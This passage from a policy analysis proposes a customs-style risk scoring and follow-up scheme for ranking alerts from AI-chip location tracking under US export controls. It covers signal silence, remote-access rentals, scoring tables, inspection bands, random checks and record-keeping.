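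Shipping records cover the chip's journey before installation. C4ADS (2026) used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Such data can show a second journey that the original American filing doesn't cover. After installation, the evidence of location is the measured delay between the chip and a landmark server. These gaps don't invalidate the comparison, but filling them would take records that BIS doesn't routinely collect.

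### Reaching a chip that is already abroad

CBP can hold in Los Angeles the container of servers from Port Klang until officers have examined it, but American officials can't do the same with 64 GPUs in Johor that trigger an alert. Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracing chips owned by foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it would require company records and possibly inspections abroad.

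BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 visits for end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates made about 88% of the visits. These figures cover all the goods that BIS controls, with no separate total for AI chips. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that in-person inspections of exported chips "don't really happen".

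Advance notice can also make a visit less reliable. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for servers already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. An inspector who only read the stickers could have reported that nothing was missing. Having each chip sign a fresh message during the visit would be a better test, because a replica wouldn't have the secret key.

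The lack of custody changes which response comes first. An investigator could start with documents, as an EU customs analyst does with a request for information, and then direct a live video tour of the racks. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could stage the tour or fake it with AI. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking users at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. BIS could make such checks a condition of the export, so the customer would have to agree to them before receiving the chips.

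### Alerts that arrive after the move

CBP receives a ship's manifest early enough to keep a suspicious container from being loaded. A chip alert may follow a sequence like this one.

1. On Monday, staff at a data centre in Johor unplug eight servers and drive them to an airport.
2. On Tuesday, the servers reach Hong Kong, and a lorry takes them to Shenzhen.
3. On Thursday, the tracking system raises an alert because it waits 72 hours before treating silence as suspicious.
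4. Three weeks later, the new owner connects a server to the internet, and a landmark in Hong Kong receives a fast reply from one of its chips.

The strongest evidence comes last. Cutting the wait to an hour would produce an alert on Monday, but it would also produce one for every server that was down for more than an hour that day.

Some diversions would produce neither of these alerts. Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay checks reveal little about chips during shipping and storage. If a shell company relabels a consignment in a warehouse and sends it on, the chips never report from their approved site, so the system has no earlier delay to compare and no interruption to detect. Catching these diversions would require a deadline for each chip's first report, perhaps 60 days after delivery.

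One purpose of customs targeting is to stop goods before they get away, and late alerts come too late for that. They still allow something close to an audit after clearance. If a buyer has ordered 2,000 GPUs in four consignments, an alert about the first could lead BIS or the seller to stop the other three. BIS could also score the export filing for each consignment before departure, as customs does, and use past alerts about the buyer as one of the indicators.

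### Many records but few known outcomes

The Nigerian data behind the DATE model had inspection results for almost 2 million declarations. Chip investigators would have far fewer.

Suppose a tenth of BIS's 1,786 post-shipment checks concerned AI chips and 5% of those found a violation. That would be 179 checks and about 9 violations a year. Suppose also that half the checks involved new buyers, who accounted for 6 of the 9 violations. New buyers would appear twice as risky as established ones, but if the two groups were equally risky, new buyers would still account for 6 or more of the 9 about a quarter of the time by chance. Analysts would need several years of results to set even this one weight with confidence.

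More alerts won't produce more outcomes unless someone has time to investigate them. BIS (2025) reported, when asking Congress for more money, that its enforcement agents were each handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than agents at comparable agencies.

Cases from outside BIS can suggest indicators, but they are a biased sample. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts. It counted only chips named in the available documents, so a model trained on these cases might miss more careful smugglers and buyers.

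At first, there would be too few outcomes to train a model like DATE. But customs services scored shipments with hand-written rules long before they had such models, and analysts could do the same for chip alerts, adjusting the weights as results came in. They could also learn from alerts that turn out to be harmless. If an operator's repair record matches the serial number of a chip that NVIDIA has received under warranty, analysts have an outcome without anyone visiting the site. An operator's unsupported explanation is weaker evidence, so analysts should record it separately.

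### One move, hundreds of alerts

If an operator moves 32 servers, each with eight GPUs, to its other data centre across town, all 256 GPUs stop reporting during the move and then report with a different delay. That triggers two alerts per GPU, or 512 in total. At a week per alert, an investigator would need about ten years to close them all, although one email to the operator might explain every alert.

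Customs already deals with a similar problem by scoring the shipment as a whole, even though it may fill several containers. IAPS likewise expects regulators to prefer monitoring groups of chips that share something, such as a buyer or shipping company. NVIDIA's software is a starting point because it collects data for each server and, NVIDIA says, groups servers at the same physical or cloud location into "compute zones".

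A simple rule could combine alerts into one event if they come from the same site and owner and begin within an hour of each other. The event would list the affected chips, so investigators could see its size without counting the same cause 512 times.

Grouping can also hide a theft. Suppose a power cut silences 2,000 GPUs and someone removes eight of them before the power returns. If the system closes the event when most of the chips are back, nobody will look for the missing eight. It should instead clear each chip as it reports again and open a new event for those still silent. A smuggler could also take one server a week, producing events too small to reach an investigator, so the system should add up each site's unexplained losses over several months.

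In Semiconductor Engineering's article, Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida describes another technique, in which servers regularly contact their neighbours and detect if one moves away. This technique doesn't establish where the servers are, so it would not detect a smuggler moving the whole group. The difference in units therefore changes only the design, and grouping should come before any scoring.

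### What silence means

A trader who leaves an address off a customs filing breaks a duty, and has a reason to supply it because the goods are held up. When a chip does not report, there may be no breach of duty, and the missing report has several possible explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The chip is in storage | Warehouse records with serial numbers, then a first report by the planned installation date |
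| The owner keeps it offline by design | Notice before disconnection, then periodic inspections |
| It is broken or retired | A repair, return or disposal record with the serial number |
| Someone has diverted it | A later reply to a landmark near a prohibited location |

A secure laboratory might keep its servers off the internet to protect its data, and Fleet Intelligence can't monitor those servers because it sends its reports to an outside cloud service. Other owners may never have installed the software, and NVIDIA has said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology. If a chip has never sent reports, no one would notice them stopping, so only a list of exported chips would show that it was missing from the system.

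The length of the silence helps to separate these explanations. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 chips, smugglers divert 10 on the same day and keep them offline. On the first day, 200 other chips are silent because of maintenance, faults or storage, so the chance that any one silent chip was diverted is 10 in 210, or about 5%. After a week, 60 of those 200 are still silent, and the chance has risen to about 14%. After a month, only 20 are still silent, and the chance is about 33%.

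Waiting a month for better odds of finding smuggling would give the smugglers a month's head start. An investigator could instead send the operator an inexpensive question on the first day and reserve visits for chips that still aren't reporting and whose absence the operator hasn't explained with evidence.

BIS or NVIDIA could make a chip's silence more like a blank customs field by requiring operators to give notice before storing, disconnecting or retiring the chip. Silence without notice would then be a breach, although sudden faults would need a grace period. Without that requirement, a fixed penalty for silence would mostly punish ordinary maintenance. The customs treatment of missing data therefore doesn't apply directly, but a score could still use silence if it considered how long the silence lasted and any explanation given.

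### Remote users whom location can't reveal

Chinese companies that can't legally buy the most advanced chips have been able to rent time on them in other countries. The customer sends its work over the internet, and the chip stays where it is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called this "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around controls on physical exports.

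BIS's November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply certain advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that provides a restricted company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or any of a group of countries that includes China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

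Suppose a data centre in Johor has 1,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a company from Shenzhen. The chips pass every location check and raise no alerts, but the rental puts the operator over the limit, so it needs a licence. Using 400 chips at each of two linked data centres wouldn't avoid this, because the rule counts their capacity together. The licence requirement can also begin long after the chips are installed. If the operator first rented them to a Malaysian university for a year, it would not need a licence for that rental, but it would need one when it switched to the Shenzhen company.

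NVIDIA's software can report how heavily a GPU is working, but not which company ultimately benefits from the work. To identify that company, investigators would need customer contracts, ownership records and the amount of computing power each customer rents. The rule requires suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a refusal or inability to answer counts as a warning sign. This warning sign works much like a customs indicator, but it comes from questions about customers, not from a chip's location.

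Older rental contracts are hard to use as evidence of bad conduct. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was outside the export regulations. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now takes the position that providing that capacity to Chinese companies has been a violation since 2023. An analyst who gave an operator risk points for a contract signed in 2024 would be assuming that BIS's current position is correct.

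The customs comparison fails for illegal rentals of remote access to chips, because these rentals don't trigger location alerts and so ranking the alerts can't find them. A scoring system could cover remote access only by adding customer data. It should also score rental risk separately from location risk, so that years of perfect location reports don't lower an operator's score for illegal rentals.

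### Where chip data are better than a declaration

A smuggler can invent a name for a customs declaration, and a customs computer may treat two spellings of a company's name as two traders. A chip's signed report is harder to fake, because copying a serial number onto a label doesn't reproduce the signature. The signature also helps investigators connect alerts about the same chip after it changes hands. An attacker might still extract the secret key from a retired chip, so a report from a chip that its owner has listed as destroyed should trigger its own alert.

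Another advantage of chip tracking is that measurements are easy to repeat. A declaration describes a shipment at a single moment, and rechecking it takes an officer's time, whereas a server can query a chip many times with almost no extra work. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply from a chip in Johor after 30 milliseconds, which is too slow to rule out Shenzhen. The landmark queries the chip 20 more times, and one reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 600 km, however slow the other replies were.

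IAPS warns that dark fibre, unused cable that a company can lease for itself, can carry signals faster than ordinary internet routes. A smuggler using it could make a chip seem closer than it is if the tracking system estimated distance from normal internet delays, but not if it used the speed of light.

A chip's score can also change every day, while customs usually stops scoring a shipment once it has released the goods. In 2025 BIS added 142 names to its Entity List of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. When BIS lists a company, software could immediately raise the score of every open alert about chips the company had bought, including chips bought years earlier. A fast reply from the approved site could lower a score just as quickly. The system would need to save each day's score and the reasons for it, so that analysts who later review a decision know what the investigator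 could see when she made it.

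## How could a customs-style score rank chip-tracking alerts?

Researchers have published proposals for several parts of a ranking system, including the order in which to check a chip's location and ways to score companies and shipments. Customs practice can supply most of the rest, such as mandatory checks, risk bands and a share of checks chosen at random.

### What researchers have proposed

Avellar and Grunewald suggest layering delay checks, video inspections and site visits. Delay checks would come first because they are relatively cheap and work almost in real time. An anomaly would trigger a video inspection or a visit. Visits cost the most, so they would be used mainly for high-risk exports.

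IAPS would have landmark servers repeat the measurement over hours or days before anyone opens an investigation. The system would flag a chip only if the suspicious readings formed a consistent pattern. Staff could then trace the signals' route, compare it with databases of network addresses and ask the internet provider how its network is laid out.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a chip that stops reporting its location. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, argues that a chip going offline would alert BIS, which could concentrate on such cases and stop worrying about chips that keep reporting consistent locations. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, is more sceptical. It points out in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal is not reliable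 evidence of diversion. A points system can accommodate both views by adding points for a missing signal without treating it as proof of diversion.

CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* proposed a rules-based risk score to help BIS decide which foreign companies belong on its restricted lists. It also proposed screening transactions automatically and having people review the ones the software flagged. But it warned that better software would create more work, since BIS analysts were already identifying more companies than staff could inspect. According to Torres Trade Law, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler says investigators are still overloaded.

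In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (full text on The Republic of Agora, 2024), Harithas recommends using data analytics to detect evasion, with machine-learning models that score each port's incoming and outgoing shipments based on past evasion. Harithas meant this tool for customs authorities, although Export Compliance Daily's *Export Enforcement Should Focus on Preapprovals, Not Blacklists, Researcher Says* (2024) describes it as one for BIS.

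Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, suggests that private auditors accredited by BIS should inspect sites at random, without relying on alerts. About 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, provided auditors visited larger sites more often. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 an inspection.

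The ranking procedure below combines these ideas with customs practice. It is new and untested, and its points, bands and quotas are invented.

### Events and forced checks

The software first groups alerts with the same site, owner and time into one event. Each event lists the chips, their owner, the data centre operator and the approved site. It also shows how many other chips the site has lost without explanation in the past six months.

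Some events then get a check whatever their score:

- a signed reply arrives too quickly for the chip to be in any permitted country
- one chip identity replies from two places too far apart for anyone to have moved the chip in time
- a chip that its owner has listed as destroyed sends a reply
- someone appears to have tampered with the tracking software or hardware
- an informant or another agency names the site or owner
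- a site has lost more than 16 chips in six months without explanation.

The rule for fast replies should use the speed-of-light limit. IAPS proposes estimating distance from a calibrated curve that holds for about 95% of observed measurements. This is more precise, but about one honest measurement in twenty would fall outside the curve. With 100,000 chips, a rule based on a single reading could force thousands of needless checks, so a suspicious calibrated estimate should only add points to the score.

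Forced checks can also use up all the investigators' time, so before adding a rule, analysts should run it on past events and count the matches. If the rules together would take more than, say, 30 of the 100 visits available in a quarter, they should narrow the rules. A forced check can be done remotely instead of through a visit. For example, if the evidence of tampering is an altered log file, an engineer can start by examining the file.

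### Scoring the remaining events

The other events get points based on signal, trade and customer data. Published accounts of smuggling suggest indicators. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), another think tank, has collected reports from Chinese chip sellers, most of whom say they work with several distributors, use shell companies abroad and rely on simple tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. Harithas's indicators include customers who decline installation or training, offer cash for large orders or have no obvious use for the product, such as a steel mill ordering advanced GPUs. BIS has published risk indicators for data centres and companies that rent out computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

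The table uses a scale on which 10 points double the odds of a diversion.

| Data | Indicator | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Silent for more than 30 days without notice | +20 |
| Signal | Different chip in the slot, with no repair record | +15 |
| Signal | Fast reply from the approved site since the alert | −40 |
| Trade | No first report within 60 days of delivery | +20 |
| Trade | Chips passed through two or more resellers | +10 |
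| Customer | First purchase less than 180 days ago | +10 |
| Customer | Declined installation and training | +10 |
| Customer | Repair or disposal record matches the serial numbers | −30 |

Both deductions depend on evidence about the particular chips, not on the owner's reputation.

Suppose a company in Johor has eight GPUs that have been silent for 35 days without notice. It bought them four months ago through two resellers, and they were its first purchase. The event scores 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 points, which multiplies the odds of diversion by 16. If 1% of all events are diversions, the odds rise from 1:99 to 16:99, a probability of about 14%. The true figure is probably lower, because the indicators for new buyers and resellers may overlap. Analysts could cap the combined points from trade and customer data until they have enough results to measure the overlap.

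These first weights would have to come from judgement. Analysts should test how much each one matters, for example by changing it by 5 points and counting how many events enter or leave the top 100. If changing one weight replaces 30 of those events and changing another replaces two, the first deserves more research.

### Weighing by consequence

A score based only on likelihood ranks one missing GPU the same as a missing data hall when diversion is equally likely in both cases. CNAS cites a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Failing to catch that one diversion would matter as much as failing to catch 300 thefts of eight-GPU servers.

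Suppose a second event involves 512 GPUs that an established company bought through two resellers. They have been silent for two days, so the event scores only 10 points and has about a 2% chance of being a diversion. If a diversion would mean that every chip in the event was gone, the expected losses are:

- Johor event: 0.14 × 8 = about 1.1 chips
- second event: 0.02 × 512 = about 10 chips.

Adding 10 points each time the number of chips doubles would rank events approximately by expected loss. The Johor event would have 70 points and the larger one 100. But large, honest data centres would then dominate the list, and a smuggler could stay near the bottom by taking one server at a time. Adding 5 points per doubling is a compromise:

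priority = likelihood points + 5 × log₂(number of chips)

Both events now have a priority of 55. The count should also reflect processing power, so that a modern chip counts for more than an old one. The system should save likelihood and priority separately, because owning many chips is not a sign of smuggling.

### Bands and a random share

The priority score puts each event in a band with a required action. The band sizes below assume that investigators face 2,000 events a quarter and can make 100 visits.

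| Band | Events | Minimum action |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | An analyst reviews the event and orders a visit unless evidence explains it |
| Medium | 400 | The operator answers questions and signs an attestation, with video if doubts remain |
| Low | 1,500 | The system repeats the measurement and sends the operator a standard question |

Forced events go into the high band unless an engineer has already resolved them remotely. Analysts could overrule any band but would have to record a reason, whether for keeping a visit or cancelling one. The boundaries between bands should move with capacity. If illness or a travel ban cut the number of visits to 60, the 40 lowest-ranked events in the high band would get a video inspection instead.

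A computer then reserves some of the checks for events chosen at random from outside the high band. Neither the operator nor the analyst should be able to waive these checks. An outside body should make the selection and compare its list with the full record of alerts, to prevent the kind of manipulation seen in Madagascar.

Some random checks should also go to sites that have raised no alerts, because a smuggler who left a decoy to respond in place of stolen chips might never appear among the 2,000 events. Grunewald's random inspections would cover such sites.

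### Graded follow-up

As with EU referrals, follow-up should usually start with the least intrusive step that could settle the question. Follow-up on the eight GPUs in Johor might proceed in these steps.

1. Repeat the measurement. Several landmark servers query the chips over a few days. If a chip sends a fast enough reply from the approved site, the system clears it. A chip that is switched off won't reply however often the landmarks ask, so the operator gets a question on the first day.
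2. Question the operator. The message asks where the chips are, why they stopped reporting, when they will report again and which documents support the answer. The operator has three working days to reply. A warranty record with matching serial numbers could clear a chip, while the word "maintenance" on its own could not.
3. Require an attestation or live video. A responsible manager signs a statement giving each chip's serial number and location, which makes it easier to penalise a lie. On video, the investigator chooses which racks the operator films and has the chips sign a fresh message during the call.
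4. Make an end-use check. Officials arrive at short notice, count the servers, select some at random for closer inspection and have the chips in them sign a message.

A high-band event can lead directly to a visit, since questions would warn a guilty operator. If an informant has named the site, or a chip has replied from a prohibited country, the chipmaker should tell BIS before it contacts anyone. BIS might prefer to follow the next consignment quietly, although every delay gives the smugglers more time to move chips. For a routine silence, asking the operator first makes more sense, because most operators are honest and a quick answer saves everyone work.

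### What a chipmaker can do without BIS

A chipmaker can take many of these steps if its sales contracts allow them.

| Step | Chipmaker | BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | Runs the queries | Sets the standard of accuracy |
| Question the operator | Requires answers by contract | Makes answers a condition of export |
| Attestation or video | Requires them by contract | Makes them a condition of export and penalises false statements |
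| Site visit | Inspects customers' sites | Makes official end-use checks |
| Stop further shipments | Refuses to sell | Refuses or revokes licences |

NVIDIA appears technically able to track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that company representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, that NVIDIA could implement the tracking measures. They put nothing in writing, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the measures "potentially infeasible" in March. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA has created a chief compliance officer position reporting to Huang and the board. That officer could be responsible for ranking the alerts.

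Chipmakers could also collect much of the trade and customer data. Export Compliance Daily (2025) describes a CNAS recommendation that BIS and chip companies add checks such as automatically scanning for signs of smuggling, verifying customers' addresses and regularly auditing distributors' sales.

The chipmaker and BIS hold different data, so they could score an alert in two steps. The chipmaker could calculate a first score from its repair records and the chips' responses to its queries. BIS could then add points based on export filings, licence applications and intelligence that it may be unable to share.

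A chipmaker also has a conflict of interest, because reporting a customer may cost it sales. It should send BIS a list of every event it closes, with the evidence, and BIS should reopen some of them at random.

BIS would struggle to make 100 visits a quarter itself. That would be 400 a year, more than a fifth of the end-use visits it reported for 2025. Grunewald notes that one BIS officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Mondaq reports that BIS has 25 such officers abroad and has asked for money to increase the number to more than 65. Accredited auditors could make many of the visits for roughly $300,000 a quarter, if Grunewald's estimate is right, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that no accreditation system exists yet.

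### A quarter with 2,000 events

Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 events in a quarter are diversions and that visiting a diversion always reveals it. The table shows how many diversions 100 visits would find on average.

| How investigators choose the visits | Expected finds | Diversions missed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 19 |
| Score with a lift of 1.75 | 1.75 | 18.25 |
| Strong score | 8 | 12 |
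| Strong score for 90 visits, random for 10 | 7.3 | 12.7 |

The lift of 1.75 comes from the 2012 audit of CBP's sea cargo score, so it only illustrates how a weak score would perform, and a score for chip-tracking alerts might do better or worse.

A weak score would also be hard to tell apart from no score. Visits guided by it would find an average of 7 diversions a year, compared with 4 for random visits. But random visits would find 7 or more in about 11% of years, so managers might need several years of results to know whether the score had helped.

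The strong score ranks 8 of the 20 diversions among its top 100 events, which gives it a hit rate of 8%, a lift of 8 and a true positive rate of 40%. But 92 of the 100 visits find nothing wrong, and 12 of the 20 diversions get no visit. Managers should expect this when they set targets, or staff may stop trusting a score that works well.

The last row moves 10 visits from the top 100 to random events among the other 1,900, which contain 12 diversions. If the 8 diversions are spread evenly through the top 100, the remaining 90 visits find 7.2. The random visits add very little:

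10 × 12 / 1,900 = 0.06

The total is about 7.3, so random selection reduces finds by roughly 0.7 a quarter, or about three a year. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because investigators would give up the 10 lowest-ranked visits.

### Why the random checks should mostly be remote

Investigators learn very little from ten random visits, which have only a 6% chance of finding any of the 12 remaining diversions. If all ten find nothing, investigators can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of the 1,900 events are diversions, compared with a true rate of 0.6% in the example. Even a full year of 40 random visits, all finding nothing, would lower that limit only to about 7%.

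Remote checks are cheap enough to do in larger numbers. If investigators checked 300 of the 1,900 events at random, the sample would contain about 1.9 diversions on average:

300 × 12 / 1,900 = 1.9

The sample would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. Each event in the sample should get the full remote check, with live video and signed replies, even if its band requires less. If each check took half a day, 300 checks would occupy two to three people for the quarter.

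Finding two diversions in the sample would suggest that the 1,900 events contained about 13, though the true number could be anywhere from about 2 to 45. The two cases would also show which diversions the score was missing. If both involved chips that had been silent for less than a week, for example, analysts would have reason to reconsider the points for short silences.

All this depends on whether remote checks can detect a diversion. If they miss half of the diversions they cover, 300 checks would detect about one on average, and the chance of detecting at least one would fall to 63%. The ten random visits are therefore still useful if investigators visit events that have just passed a remote check, because they could show whether operators are faking what the cameras record.

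### When a remote check is wrong

A guilty operator might be wrongly cleared by using staged video, replica servers or false documents. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) mentions fake compliance audits among the methods used in smuggling cases that came to light in March 2026. Staging is harder when the investigator chooses at random what to inspect, and signed replies expose replicas. A signed reply should also reach a nearby landmark quickly, because otherwise the chip could be answering from another country while the camera shows a replica.

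Other errors make an honest operator look suspicious. IAPS notes that internet providers in some regions send domestic traffic through points outside the country, which makes delays misleading. Repeating the measurement may not help, because traffic that takes the same detour every day produces suspicious readings every time. An error in a landmark's recorded position has a similar effect. Investigators should therefore repeat the test from different landmarks and over different networks.

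Even a low rate of false alarms can use up the visits. Suppose remote checks wrongly flag 5% of harmless events and miss half of the diversions. Among the 300 random checks, they would flag about 15 harmless events and one diversion. Visiting all 16 would exceed the random share of visits. If a second check of a different kind, such as a request for repair records, cleared 12 of the harmless events, investigators could visit the other three and the diversion.

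A failed remote check should lead to another check before any penalty, because the operator's camera connection may have dropped or its security policy may forbid filming near customers' machines. The operator could offer another kind of proof, such as an independent auditor's visit, but it shouldn't be able to refuse every option.

### What to log

Customs audits show how hard it is to judge a score without good records. For each event, the system should save:

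- the original alerts, the chips in the event and the reason for grouping them
- every version of the score, with the rules that matched, the points and the data available that day
- the reason for the check (forced, scored or random) and, for random checks, the chance of selection
- each follow-up step, its date, the person responsible, the evidence and the time spent
- any decision to overrule the band or skip a step, with the reason
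- the outcome, including checks that found nothing, and how reliable it is.

Analysts need to know each event's chance of selection to estimate how many diversions they missed. They should keep unresolved events in a separate category, or a model might learn to treat them as evidence that no diversion occurred.

CSIS wanted BIS software to trace the source of each piece of data, so that officials could use the results in law enforcement. Records of those sources would also let an operator challenge a mistake, such as a score based on data about another company with a similar name.

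### When to re-test the weights

Analysts should compare the score with the random checks every quarter, but they shouldn't change the weights after every bad result. An effective score that finds an average of 8 diversions a quarter will, by chance, find 4 or fewer in about 10% of quarters. Two such quarters in a row would happen only about 1% of the time, so CBP's practice of reviewing its weights after two quarters below target would suit this example.

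Some changes justify an immediate test:

- NVIDIA releases a new generation of chips or changes its tracking software
- BIS changes the licensing rules or adds a large customer to the Entity List
- alerts from one region suddenly increase
- random checks find two diversions of the same kind in the low band.

Before adopting new weights, analysts should run the old and new versions on the same saved events and compare how many known diversions each puts in its top 100. The events should come from a quarter whose results the analysts did not use to set the weights. They should not count unchecked events as harmless. If a new version ranks many unchecked events highly, it may deserve a trial on part of the visits, since past results can't show whether it is right about them.

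With so few real diversions, investigators should also test the system with staged ones. BIS could ask a cooperative operator to remove a few servers without telling the analysts, then see how the score ranks the removal and whether the remote checks detect the missing servers. If the checks detected 28 of 40 staged removals, the measured detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. Investigators should treat this result as optimistic, because real smugglers may be better at hiding a loss than a cooperative operator.
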